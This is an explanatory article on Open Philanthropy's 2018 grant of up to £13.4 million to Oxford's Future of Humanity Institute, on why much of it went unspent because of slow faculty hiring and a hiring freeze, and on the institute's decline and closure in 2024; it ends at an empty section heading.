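# Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and why much of it went unspent

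## What did Open Philanthropy give the institute in 2018, and on what terms?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects, especially the risk of extinction and the consequences of advanced artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and the university closed it in April 2024. In July 2018 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, recommended a series of awards to FHI worth up to £13.4 million over three years. Oxford called the gift the largest in the history of its Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged. According to its final report, FHI never spent a large part of the money.

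### The institute and its faculty

FHI began as a three-year project. In 2005 James Martin, a computing entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small share of it paid for Bostrom and a few colleagues, as the journalist Tom Ough recounts in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025). One of those colleagues, Anders Sandberg, stayed to the end and wrote the final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). It is the most detailed account from inside, though Sandberg warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete.

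In the institute's first years, Bostrom had three salaried researchers. They worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement (drugs or devices that might make people cleverer or longer-lived), partly because the European Union was paying for a project on it. They also became increasingly interested in existential risk (events that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) and in how to reason about such uncertain subjects. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. The institute then received more money and hired more staff. The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program (GovAI), which became FHI's largest team, and just before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff.

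FHI remained a unit of the university and was not a separate charity or company. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Senior Research Scholar* job description is headed "Faculty of Philosophy" and lists FHI only as the place of work. The post was for 24 months, on grade 7 of the university's pay scale, at £32,236 to £36,609 a year. A decade earlier, *Vacancy*, an advertisement on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, also offered a two-year fellowship on grade 7, at an institute "hosted by the Oxford Faculty of Philosophy".

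So the university employed the researchers and set their pay, and FHI's money was kept in an account within the faculty. The faculty also had a say in whom FHI hired. Its staff interviewed Sandberg in 2005, and he writes that outside faculty members on appointment panels pushed the early hires towards people with conventional academic output. He says senior appointments from other disciplines were "nearly impossible to arrange". *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an earlier article by Ough, notes that new recruits had to fit into Oxford's pay structure however much funders gave. Bostrom told Ough about a Yale Law School graduate who came as an unpaid intern, did office chores, and later became a junior administrator at a salary Bostrom described as next to nothing.

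### Who paid before 2018

FHI was short of money for its first decade. The figures below come from Sandberg, except those in the last three rows, which come from Open Philanthropy.

| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, founding grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, Future of Technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| A private donor, supplementing that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
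| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, to FHI researchers | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | after *Superintelligence* | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy, biosecurity | 2016 | £88,922 |
| Open Philanthropy, general support | 2017 | £1,620,452 |
| Open Philanthropy, global catastrophic risks | 2018 | up to £13,428,434 |

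The Oxford Martin School, which Martin's gift created, has given two end dates for its funding of FHI. In *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the school dated that funding from 2005 to 2015, but on another page, *The Future of Humanity Institute*, it said direct funding ended in 2012. Sandberg's breakdown probably explains most of the difference, since the founding grant ran out in 2012 and a second programme continued after that.

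Sandberg divides FHI's income from 2005 to 2016 into 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. These three sources gave a little over £4 million in total. He evidently leaves out academic grants, such as the European ones.

Some of this money was for research the funder wanted. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers who all relied on the same few models of catastrophe risk might all fail together. FHI researchers spent several years on the problem and produced a scoring system for such risk in 2015. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", and similarly complains that staff throughout the early period took on less relevant research to pay the bills. A funder that shared FHI's priorities was therefore worth more to the institute than the sum suggests.

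### The grantmaker and its first two grants

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell (2017), a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 and is now called Coefficient Giving. It speaks of "recommending" grants because its staff investigate a possible grant and then, according to its *Governance* page, usually recommend it to a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity that pays out on the donors' advice. Tuna and Moskovitz supply most of the money. In some cases Open Philanthropy pays directly or makes its recommendation to Good Ventures. These arrangements are presumably why the Martin School named both Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as donors in 2018, while the university's version of the announcement named only Open Philanthropy.

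Open Philanthropy's first grant to FHI, recorded in *Future of Humanity Institute — Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2017), was £88,922 towards hiring Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist. Open Philanthropy regarded it as an early part of the larger grant that followed in March 2017.

*Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) sets out Open Philanthropy's thinking on that larger grant. At the time, FHI took in and spent about £1 million a year, and most of its income came from academic grants that were irregular and hard to predict. It planned to put £1 million of the new money into its unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to use the rest for junior staff.

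The argument for reserves was about hiring. With a year's money in reserve, FHI could make a candidate a firm offer instead of one that depended on a pending grant application. It could also promise to keep someone on between grants. Open Philanthropy thought FHI could do much less of this with £327,000 in reserve.

Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, knew FHI well and had co-written an FHI report on technological risks in 2014. He considered Bostrom an unusually original thinker and *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date, and he saw increasing Bostrom's output as a key potential benefit of the grant. Other points in FHI's favour were the breadth of its researchers and its technical collaboration with Google DeepMind. Open Philanthropy also called FHI a "shovel-ready opportunity", meaning it could use the money immediately.

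Open Philanthropy was frank about its reservations. Junior researchers at FHI got little attention from a senior figure like the head of a laboratory, and Open Philanthropy thought more guidance might improve their choice of projects. Much of the institute's most important work came from Bostrom, whose own research already had funding and who gave junior staff limited guidance, so extra money might increase FHI's impact much less than proportionally. FHI also had little experience of policy work and limited technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology, though recent hires gave some hope that its technical skill would improve.

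The risks Open Philanthropy listed in 2017 all concern the people inside FHI. It did not list any risk from the host institution, such as the faculty's procedures or its capacity to handle more appointments, though it did plan to ask afterwards whom FHI had hired and whether the reserves had been useful.

### The 2018 award

Sixteen months later, Open Philanthropy agreed to give the institute up to £13,428,434 over three years, as a series of awards rather than a single grant, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*. That is at most about £4.5 million a year, for an institute whose whole annual budget had been about £1 million in early 2017.

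Oxford announced the gift that October as up to £13.3 million. That figure matches an earlier version of the award on Good Ventures' website, last updated in September 2019, which gives a ceiling of £13,328,434. The later ceiling is exactly £100,000 higher, and neither organisation explains this small difference.

The University of Oxford said in *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* that the donation included £6 million up front, "with further funds contingent on hiring". Open Philanthropy likewise made the remainder "conditional on successful hiring". The Martin School described the further money as "earmarked for the recruitment of staff", which could suggest that it was already available, but the funder's own wording takes precedence, and it set a condition. Up to about £7.4 million, or 55% of the maximum total, therefore depended on FHI hiring staff. Neither Oxford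 nor Open Philanthropy said publicly what would count as successful hiring, including how many people FHI had to hire, how senior they had to be, or by what date.

The money was for work on risks from advanced AI, on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and on macrostrategy, FHI's term for the study of how present choices affect the very long-run future. Open Philanthropy put a training programme under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt first among the grant's largest parts, and FHI would have to recruit for it. The other large parts were for keeping and attracting researchers in biosecurity and in GovAI. People often shorten the grant's purpose to "AI governance and biosecurity", which leaves out the training programme.

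The training scheme was the Research Scholars Programme, which gave early-career researchers two years at the institute. Sandberg writes that many people applied for FHI's jobs, but staff often found them too narrow and too little interested in connecting their work with anyone else's. So FHI decided to train the kind of researchers it wanted. The 2018 money was to cover the programme's costs until 2021. The University of Oxford added that FHI scholarships would fully fund the studies of up to eight graduate students, and it also listed technical research on AI safety among the purposes of the money.

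Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy's support as "generous and unrestricted". That fits the general support of 2017 better than the 2018 package, which had named purposes and a condition on more than half of the money, though the purposes were broad enough to cover most of what FHI already did.

Oxford said in October 2018 that the grant was the largest donation in the Faculty of Philosophy's history, and Sandberg repeats the claim with the qualification "at the time". Oxford described the gift as "up to" £13.3 million, so the comparison seems to rest on the maximum. The university did not name the previous record, so it is unclear whether the £6 million up front would have been enough to break it. The record was also only for the faculty, since Martin's gift to the university in 2005 had been more than five times as large.

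### Recommended, committed and spent

"The 2018 grant" can refer to three different sums. Open Philanthropy recommended a maximum of £13,428,434, which FHI would receive if everything went to plan. It initially committed to pay £6 million, an amount that could grow as FHI hired. By the last update, in January 2021, the commitment had reached $12,250,810, or between £9 million and £10 million at the exchange rates of the period. FHI spent less than the amount committed.

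The commitment of 12.25 million dollars is easy to confuse with the ceiling of 13.4 million pounds, but it is worth far less. Open Philanthropy's list of grants to FHI shows the committed figure, not the ceiling. The list has separate entries for further grants to the Research Scholars Programme and for doctoral posts, which are not part of the 2018 award.

Open Philanthropy gave no public reason for tying the money to hiring, but its doubts in 2017 suggest one. If extra funds might bring diminishing returns, it was ordinary caution to release them only as FHI found good people to use them. Meeting the condition depended on FHI attracting researchers and the faculty appointing them, and FHI controlled only the first. Once FHI found a candidate, the post still needed a grade on the university's scale, an appointment panel and a university contract before the person could count as a hire. A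 delay at that stage would leave salary money already in the account unspent and weaken the case for releasing more.

The amounts involved called for a lot of appointments. At £36,609, the top of the scale advertised for research scholars, £4.5 million a year would pay about 120 salaries. Even if senior pay, pensions and overheads doubled the average cost of a post, it would pay for around 60, half as many again as FHI employed from all sources at its peak. (The scholarships and other costs would bring the number down somewhat.)

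FHI's use of short contracts added to the number of posts it had to fill. Sandberg explains that because dismissing anyone at Oxford was "basically impossible", the institute offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30% of them. If all 40 staff had been on such terms, about 16 contracts would have run out each year, and FHI would have had to fill some 11 posts annually to stay the same size. The growth Open Philanthropy was offering to fund required further hires, and every appointment had to go through the faculty.

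## Why did so much of the money go unspent?

FHI grew quickly after the 2018 award, but never to the size the full sum could have supported. Sandberg attributes the unspent money to the faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring and its later freeze on FHI's hiring. The freeze was more drastic, but it probably began more than two years into the three-year grant, so slow hiring must explain much of the shortfall.

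### What the money built

FHI's offices in Littlegate House, in central Oxford, were at their fullest in October 2019, fifteen months after the award. About 40 staff shared them with interns, summer fellows and visiting academics. Sandberg remembers desks in every conceivable space and research meetings with standing room only.

Alongside the Research Scholars Programme, FHI started doctoral scholarships in 2018 for Oxford students whose work was close to its own, in subjects from law and engineering to clinical medicine and zoology. Two of the research scholars worked with the researcher Owain Evans on a test of whether AI systems answer truthfully, which major AI developers still use (Ough 2025, *The Anti-Catastrophe League*).

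GovAI also expanded, and FHI had a biosecurity team. FHI still had other funders, so the 2018 grant did not pay for all of this work.

A lack of office space probably also limited hiring. The award could have paid for dozens more people, but Littlegate House had no room for them. FHI moved to Trajan House during the pandemic, where Ough found the rooms not much more spacious. Neither he nor Sandberg lists office space among the reasons the money went unspent, but the shortage would have made faster growth awkward even if the faculty had approved every appointment promptly.

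### Slow hiring

Each FHI appointment took up the faculty administrators' time, and by Ough's account FHI eventually became larger than the faculty. Its contracts were also short, so posts came up again often. Bostrom told Ough that the faculty was used to appointing someone to teach ancient philosophy and looking for a successor when that person retired 40 years later. This is a caricature, but an office that expected to make a few long-lasting appointments would have struggled with FHI's turnover.

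It is unclear how much time FHI lost this way. Sandberg does not say how long an appointment took or how many posts stayed empty. Ough reports one case, described by a former member of Bostrom's team, in which the faculty moved so slowly that FHI lost a new hire.

The faculty's procedures also affected whom FHI could appoint. Sandberg complains that senior appointments from other disciplines were almost impossible, but he doesn't say when this was so. His remark about outside philosophers on appointment panels concerns the institute's first years, so it is weak evidence about the period after 2018. He also says FHI could not hire people without a conventional academic background, such as a postdoctoral post at an elite university, which practically blocked it from hiring some people from under-represented groups. If these limits still applied after 2018, they would have mattered a great deal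 for this grant, because biosecurity and AI governance need biologists, lawyers and political scientists more than philosophers. The limits were not absolute, since Dafoe, a political scientist, had joined in 2017.

Sandberg describes a small grant that took 308 emails to get into FHI's account within the faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. One of FHI's administrators jokingly defined a unit called "the Oxford" as the work of reading and writing 308 emails, which comes to about 26 hours at five minutes an email. Sandberg does not date the episode or say how large the grant was. It was presumably worse than the usual case, since it became an office joke, but the transfer should have been routine once the grant was approved.

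Bostrom believes matters got worse before hiring stopped. He told Ough he wished he had closed FHI in 2019 or 2020, when there were "more rules, dictated limitations, new procedures". He did not say which rules he meant.

### The Covid forecasting project

One example shows how the university's procedures could stop a project that already had an offer of money. In the first months of the pandemic, FHI researchers set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project. According to Sandberg, it gave officials from several governments analysis tailored to their needs, and its website reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led the project, then wanted to produce forecasts for the months ahead.

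*How we failed* (Kulveit and Leech, 2022) describes what this would have involved. By about June 2020 the team had estimates of how well measures such as closing bars reduced infection, and of how the virus varied with the seasons. It also had forecasters who could predict what would lead governments to impose new restrictions. Modellers and developers would have combined all this into a public dashboard for Western countries. Kulveit thinks the dashboard could have warned of new waves about three months ahead.

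A large funder from outside effective altruism (a movement, closely tied to FHI, that tries to work out how to do the most good) offered about $100,000. Oxford could not accept the money in a way that would let the team contract superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, in time. Ough says the money was for external software engineers. The team may have wanted both, and either way it needed to pay outsiders at short notice.

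Kulveit's team next tried to take the money through a charity. This failed because the funder could give only to charities it had vetted, and vetting a new one would have taken too long and cost too much for a donation of that size. The team then looked for a funder within effective altruism but found none willing, so the expansion never happened.

Kulveit therefore blames the funder as well as the university for being inflexible, while Ough's version does not blame the funder. Kulveit acknowledges his conflict of interest. He thinks the dashboard would probably have been the best of its kind, but he led the project, and his team never got to do the work.

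The case dates from mid-2020, and Ough dates the freeze to late that year. If he is right, the freeze had not yet begun, and ordinary procedure stopped the project. The $100,000 was new money, not part of the unspent 2018 grant. That grant did cover pandemic preparedness, so it is odd that FHI did not use some of it. Kulveit does not discuss this. Perhaps FHI had already allotted the money, or perhaps the university would have been just as slow to contract forecasters with it.

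### The freeze

Sandberg writes that the faculty imposed a freeze on hiring and fundraising "starting in 2020". Ough dates the freeze to late 2020, says it shocked FHI's staff, and attributes it to the university rather than the faculty. The freeze prevented FHI from taking on new staff or research scholars.

A former employee who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as jtm dates the start of the trouble to early 2021, saying that the Research Scholars Programme tried to recruit a new group that January and could not. This is consistent with a freeze that began late in 2020. The January intake would then have been the first large round of recruitment it affected, and a junior member of staff might well have learned of it only at that point. By their own account, jtm knew little beyond what came from colleagues and a few university emails. Neither the faculty nor the university appears to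 have published a notice that would settle the date.

The freeze had exceptions. Ough reports that it "briefly thawed every now and then on a negotiated basis", though he does not say how many people FHI appointed this way. It also seems not to have applied to people who already had an offer. The same former employee remembers receiving one in late 2020 and joined in October 2021.

According to the BBC's news report *Coronavirus* (2020), Oxford announced a separate, university-wide recruitment freeze in April 2020 to save money during the pandemic, initially for 12 months. Under the University of Oxford's *Recruitment freeze and Redeployment Protocol*, the freeze applied to posts that the university funded itself. Cherwell, the student newspaper, reported that research posts fully funded by external grants were exempt. Most of the posts that Open Philanthropy wanted FHI to fill would have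 been funded this way. The university-wide freeze could have affected FHI indirectly by making it harder for the faculty to hire its own administrators, but neither Sandberg nor Ough suggests that it did.

There is better evidence that the later freeze was aimed at FHI alone. jtm points out that the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), another research institute in the same faculty, kept recruiting long after FHI had to stop. GPI could also still receive new money. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2021)* records that in June 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended giving it £2,391,333 over four years through the university.

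The hiring freeze, unlike the fundraising freeze, prevented FHI from spending money it already had from the 2018 grant. FHI could not use salary money for new people, and it could not earn further instalments, which depended on successful hiring. It also could not readily replace people who left as their contracts ran out, so its spending on salaries would have fallen as well.

### How much FHI left unspent

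Sandberg writes that "a large part" of the grant remained unspent, but nobody seems to have published a figure. No university accounts, freedom-of-information response or statement by Open Philanthropy appears to show how much FHI used or whether it returned the rest.

Open Philanthropy had committed $12.25 million of the award by January 2021. At $1.31 to the pound, roughly the rate when it made the award, that is about £9.4 million, or 70% of the ceiling. At $1.22, the rate it used for a grant to FHI in May 2020, it would be £10 million, or 75%. The real figure could be somewhat different because Open Philanthropy converted the instalments at different dates.

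If the £9.4 million estimate is right, Open Philanthropy had committed about £3.4 million beyond the initial £6 million, presumably because it accepted that at least some of FHI's hiring was successful. About £4 million remained uncommitted. Sandberg gives the grant's size as £13.3 million, the maximum, so his "large part" probably includes this £4 million, which FHI may never have received.

It is harder to say how much of the committed money FHI did not spend. As a rough check, if FHI had employed 40 people from the day of the award at £73,000 a year each, twice the top salary it advertised for a research scholar, they would have cost about £7.3 million by the end of 2020. Other funders were paying part of that. On these assumptions, at least £2 million of the committed money was still unspent then, leaving aside scholarships and other costs. FHI could have spent some of it on existing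 staff in later years, so this is not an estimate of what was left at the end.

A larger figure, about £10 million in the bank in 2020, circulates online. It comes from Sandberg's sentence about the grant, not from any accounts. It looks too high for this award alone, because Open Philanthropy had committed only about that much in total and FHI had been spending it for two years.

FHI was already well behind on spending the grant when the freeze began, so the freeze explains only part of the unspent money. At an even rate, FHI would have spent about £11 million of the full award by the end of 2020. Open Philanthropy had committed less than that by January 2021, and some of what it had committed was presumably for later costs. Some delay was to be expected, since FHI could not have more than quadrupled its spending at once, but the freeze then kept it from catching up.

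### Later grants

Open Philanthropy made further grants to FHI after 2018, totalling about $7.9 million. Its records *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* and *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* cover the grants it made before the freeze. The largest of these later grants came after the freeze.

| Date | Purpose | Amount | Route, where stated |
|---|---|---|---|
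| February 2020 | Doctoral posts | $939,263 | |
| May 2020 | Future research scholars (two grants) | $1,586,224 | |
| April 2021 | Programmes for early-career researchers, over two years | $3,121,861 | University of Oxford |
| August 2021 | Survey of economists about future growth | $30,000 | |
| November 2021 | Administration and operations | $400,000 | Effective Ventures Foundation UK |
| December 2022 | Office space | $1,835,390 (£1.5 million) | Effective Ventures Foundation UK |

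(The April 2021 date comes from jtm, and that of the survey from Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Economist Survey*, a page on a site that collects grant records.)

The institute received more money even though it could not spend what it had. The research scholars probably got more because the 2018 award covered their programme only until 2021, and anyone who began a two-year post in late 2020 would have stayed beyond that. The decision-makers were also different. A committee set the sums for the doctoral posts and the scholars by combining its members' judgments, whereas Beckstead had investigated the 2018 award.

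The last two grants in the table bypassed the university. Effective Ventures was the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had offices in Trajan House, and it could pay FHI's running costs without using the faculty's account. Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation — Office Space* notes that several other organisations shared the space, so the office grant was not for FHI alone.

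FHI could also get outside help through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an American charity that hires contractors and part-time staff on behalf of university researchers. BERI (2017) already expected to work with FHI when it wrote its grant proposal that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $478,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, for BERI's collaboration with FHI. Open Philanthropy had supported BERI's work with a research centre at Berkeley, partly because it thought universities often found it hard to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help.

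Such routes could pay for offices, contractors and support staff. They were less useful for employing researchers at FHI, the 2018 grant's main purpose, because those researchers needed university contracts.

The April 2021 grant is harder to reconcile with a freeze on fundraising. Open Philanthropy says the money was to go through the University of Oxford, and FHI staff reviewed the announcement before publication. The freeze may have stopped FHI from seeking new funders but allowed existing ones to renew their support, and Open Philanthropy did describe this grant as following its support of May 2020. FHI may also have applied before the freeze, or negotiated an exception as it sometimes did for hiring. Or Open Philanthropy may have recommended the money and the university never accepted all of it. The first explanation seems the most natural, but nothing in the public record confirms it.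 The grant did not restart the programme. After leaving FHI, jtm reported that the programme had still not been able to bring in any new scholars.

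## How did the institute go from a hiring freeze to closure?

Because most of FHI's staff had contracts of two or three years, the faculty's hiring freeze could shrink the institute without any dismissals. FHI could not replace people who resigned or whose contracts ended, however much money it had. By June 2022, some 18 months after the freeze began, its headcount was back to its 2017 level, according to Ough. The university closed the institute less than two years later.

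### How FHI shrank

At its usual renewal rate, FHI would have lost about 11 people a year as contracts ended, or 17 of its 40 staff by June 2022, even if nobody resigned. It may have extended more contracts once it could not replace people, but some staff left early, and GovAI, its largest team, left as a group in 2021. Ough does not give the 2017 headcount, but it was probably below 20, since FHI's budget at the start of that year was about £1 million.

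The freeze also defeated part of the purpose of Open Philanthropy's 2017 funding. The larger reserves were mainly for hiring, but FHI could now make hardly any offers, so at best the reserves helped it keep its existing staff.

Sandberg most regrets the loss of the junior researchers, who were the most exposed. A research scholar who started a two-year post in autumn 2020, just before the freeze, would have finished in autumn 2022, and no new group would have followed.

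Departures also made work harder for those who stayed. The former employee who joined in October 2021 went part-time after about three months, partly to work for an organisation with a more cohesive strategy, and the online biosecurity seminar they had been running stopped. Their line manager left in mid-2022, and they never got another. Regular meetings where staff presented their work also seem to have stopped.

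The administrators were under even more strain. Ough reports that Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations posts at FHI, sometimes worked 22 hours a day. When she left in June 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. This made FHI more dependent on the faculty's administrators just as relations with the faculty were at their worst. That year FHI also lost the ability to update its own website.

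FHI continued to do research. It started a programme on digital minds, which studied what AI sentience would mean for ethics and policy, and in 2021 it co-wrote a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks. Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord were still running a weekly seminar in early 2023, with four to 15 people attending. The former employee described FHI at that point as a handful of researchers with a great deal of academic freedom and very little organisation around them.

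### The appeal to the vice-chancellor

FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to make the case for more autonomy to Oxford's vice-chancellor, the head of the university. FHI staff told Ough that this was poorly received. Ough says only that the episode happened before August 2021, and he does not report what Open Philanthropy proposed or how the vice-chancellor replied.

The approach might have caused offence because FHI was going over the faculty's head, through a donor that still had millions of pounds to release. This is a guess, since only FHI's side has described the episode.

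### GovAI leaves

Sandberg writes that GovAI left the university in 2021 "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" imposed by the faculty's administration, and that it has done very well since as the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. After leaving, it could hire without asking the faculty.

When GovAI left, FHI lost its largest team. It also lost one of the main uses for the 2018 grant, which was to keep and attract GovAI researchers. Sandberg does not say whether any of the money went with them.

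### The Future of Humanity Foundation

FHI's leaders had also been setting up their own charity. The Future of Humanity Foundation was incorporated on 25 March 2020 and registered as a charity on 23 November 2020, according to its Charity Commission page. Its stated object was to advance education, including by supporting FHI and other projects on humanity's long-term prospects. Bostrom chaired the board, and the other trustees included Singh, Tallinn and Beckstead. Beckstead had investigated the 2018 award for Open Philanthropy.

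Work on the Foundation began months before the freeze, so it cannot have started as a response to the freeze. But FHI staff were already worried. One of them told Ough that in a 2019 brainstorming exercise on what might destroy the institute, many people suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze.

*Seeking a CEO for new x risk funding charity in the UK*, a notice evidently from 2020, gives the best idea of the plan. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) The chief executive was to get the Foundation registered as a charity and visa sponsor, pay out donors' money, and recruit contractors and staff. A visa sponsor can employ people from abroad, so the founders may have wanted the Foundation to hire researchers itself, without going through the faculty.

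The Foundation never came close to that scale. In the year to March 2022 it took in about £270,000 and spent about £73,000, roughly the cost of one researcher. The former employee worked at FHI for more than a year and never heard about the Foundation.

The Foundation filed its last accounts on 31 January 2023. According to Companies House's *Company Overview for Future of Humanity Foundation (12534063)*, the company dissolved on 28 May 2024, six weeks after FHI closed. Two years later, in late May 2026, the charity was still on the official register, and the Charity Commission's *Governance Future of Humanity Foundation* page listed its reports as 850 days overdue.

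None of the trustees seems to have explained publicly why the plan failed. One likely reason is that FHI already had enough money, and the Foundation, as a charity, could raise more outside Oxford but could not appoint anyone to a university post. The people behind the plan also had other problems. Singh left FHI in June 2022, and by January 2023 Bostrom was in trouble with the university.

### Plans to move or reorganise

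Ough lists four other ideas that senior staff discussed in these years. He does not date them, and he gives no specific reason why two of them failed.

| Plan | What it might have solved | Why it failed, as far as is known |
|---|---|---|
| A chief executive would run FHI, with Bostrom directing research | Complaints about Bostrom's management | No reason given |
| FHI would join one of Oxford's colleges | Dependence on the faculty | No reason given |
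| FHI would move to the Faculty of Physics | Dependence on the Faculty of Philosophy | FHI staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotage |
| FHI would leave Oxford | All of the university's restrictions | Staff valued the connection with Oxford |

In his resignation letter of August 2021, Cotton-Barratt accused Bostrom of neglecting dealings with the university. A chief executive could have taken these over, but the hiring freeze would still have applied, and FHI would probably have needed an exception even to appoint an outsider as chief executive.

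FHI seems to have got further with joining the physics faculty than with joining a college, since Ough says it was in discussions with physics. He offers no evidence for the alleged sabotage beyond the staff's suspicion. A transfer would presumably have needed the cooperation of the faculty FHI was trying to leave, so it could have been delayed without any sabotage.

GovAI's success shows that independence was possible, at least for a team with a clear subject and its own funders. The rest of FHI had more to lose by leaving Oxford, because the affiliation gave its stranger research topics some respectability. An independent institute would also have had to settle what happened to the money in the faculty's account.

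### The review, FTX and the email

According to the former employee, the faculty formally reviewed FHI in early 2022. The former employee was confident that the review concerned FHI alone, and had an email from the faculty that gave the same impression, but never heard the result. Another contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum remembers being consulted about FHI's position within Oxford, and "various options" for it, in a review before the row over Bostrom's email. If this was the same review, the university was already considering changes to FHI's position well before the row. The faculty does not appear to have published any findings.

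That summer, outside help seemed to be available. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had become a billionaire and was planning to give large sums to the causes FHI worked on. FHI staff were among those travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where he was based. "The mood was pretty buoyant," Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, told Ough. More money would not have lifted the freeze, but it could have created jobs elsewhere for people who were leaving.

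FTX collapsed that November, though Ough puts the collapse in October. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues announced on 10 November that they had quit the fund through which FTX made many of its grants (*The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, 2022). Bankman-Fried had defrauded his customers, and the scandal damaged the reputation of effective altruism and of institutions close to it, including FHI.

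Two months later Bostrom caused a scandal of his own. On 9 January 2023 he published an email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, when he was 23, together with an apology. In the email he had asserted that black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to illustrate how most people would hear that claim. Émile P. Torres, a former supporter turned critic of longtermism (the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority), had found the email, and Bostrom expected it to come out. He wrote that he completely repudiated the email, and that whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups was outside his expertise. Some FHI staff were among those who disapproved of the apology. The former employee resigned that month, partly to avoid being associated with the institute.

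The university suspended Bostrom while it and the faculty investigated. He could not contact his colleagues or do any FHI work. Ough was told that when FHI's staff asked the university what would happen to the institute, it refused to discuss this with them because it was a matter for the director. So for about seven months nobody at FHI could negotiate on its behalf, which would have made any remaining rescue plan very hard to pursue.

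In August 2023 a representative of Oxford wrote to Bostrom that the university did not consider him a racist or think he held racist views, and that it considered his apology sincere. He returned to his duties.

### Closure

A few months later, in late 2023, the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. Under the freeze, FHI couldn't replace people who left, but evidently it could still keep some of its existing staff. Now it would lose them too as their contracts ran out.

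Hammond heard about the closure from a university IT worker, who told him at his desk in March 2024 that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. He told Ough he wasn't even surprised. Bostrom, who was working in a chalet in the Alps, later said the news was a relief because he had expected the faculty to let the institute "bleed out".

FHI closed on 16 April 2024 and replaced its website with a short statement, which Ord posted. The statement described "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty, followed by the freeze and the decision on contracts. Ord had organised a pub gathering that staff called the wake. In his speech there, he said that FHI's death had been overdetermined, meaning it had more than one sufficient cause.

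Oxford issued a three-sentence statement on the closure. The university said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It acknowledged the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field" and said researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue it. When Ough sent Oxford a detailed list of questions, the university replied with the same statement.

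The only more specific explanation comes from Bostrom. He told Ough that the university said it was closing FHI because it lacked the operational capacity to manage it. He also said he had asked whether the 1996 email played any part, and the university told him it had not. Oxford has not contradicted him. By late 2023, however, FHI was a fraction of its former size and must have needed far less administration than in 2019, so lack of capacity is a strange reason for closing it then. It would make more sense if the faculty was thinking of the work involved in letting FHI grow again.

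### Where the people and the research went

Much of FHI's work has continued under other names, mostly outside the university. In 2024 Ord was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. By 2025 he had joined Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Fin Moorhouse, a former FHI researcher, and William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, also work there. Forethought's offices are in Oxford, but it is not part of the university, so it can hire without the faculty's approval.

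Sandberg went to the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, a new institute in Stockholm where Ough thinks he will have much the same freedom he had at FHI. Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on AI safety, co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI systems. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, continued to work on AI governance and strategy. Bostrom told Ough he had had his "fill of academia", and his website later described him as principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, named after one of FHI's fields. Ough counts dozens of other former staff at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies.

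Some of the research stayed in Oxford. The Martin School's AI Governance Initiative took on a few people with FHI connections. The faculty's other institute of this kind, GPI, stayed open longer than FHI but has since closed.

Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab inside the Faculty of Philosophy. The lab was to do "big-picture thinking" about a future in which AI helps people flourish, which sounds much like FHI. Ough assumes that the university meant it as a replacement, but with entirely new staff and much more attention to classical philosophy. He cites no statement from Oxford confirming this and doesn't say how large the lab was to be. If it was small, the faculty could have had room for it but not for an institute that wanted to appoint dozens of people on short contracts.

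## Was the faculty, the institute's management or something else responsible?

People who worked at FHI mostly agree that it could not hire because its relationship with the faculty had broken down, but they disagree about whose fault that was. The faculty has not given its side, so nearly all the evidence comes from former FHI staff, including the evidence against FHI. That evidence points more towards poor management and a bad fit between the two organisations than towards a plan to destroy the institute, though it was the faculty that decided to freeze hiring.

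### Obstruction by the faculty

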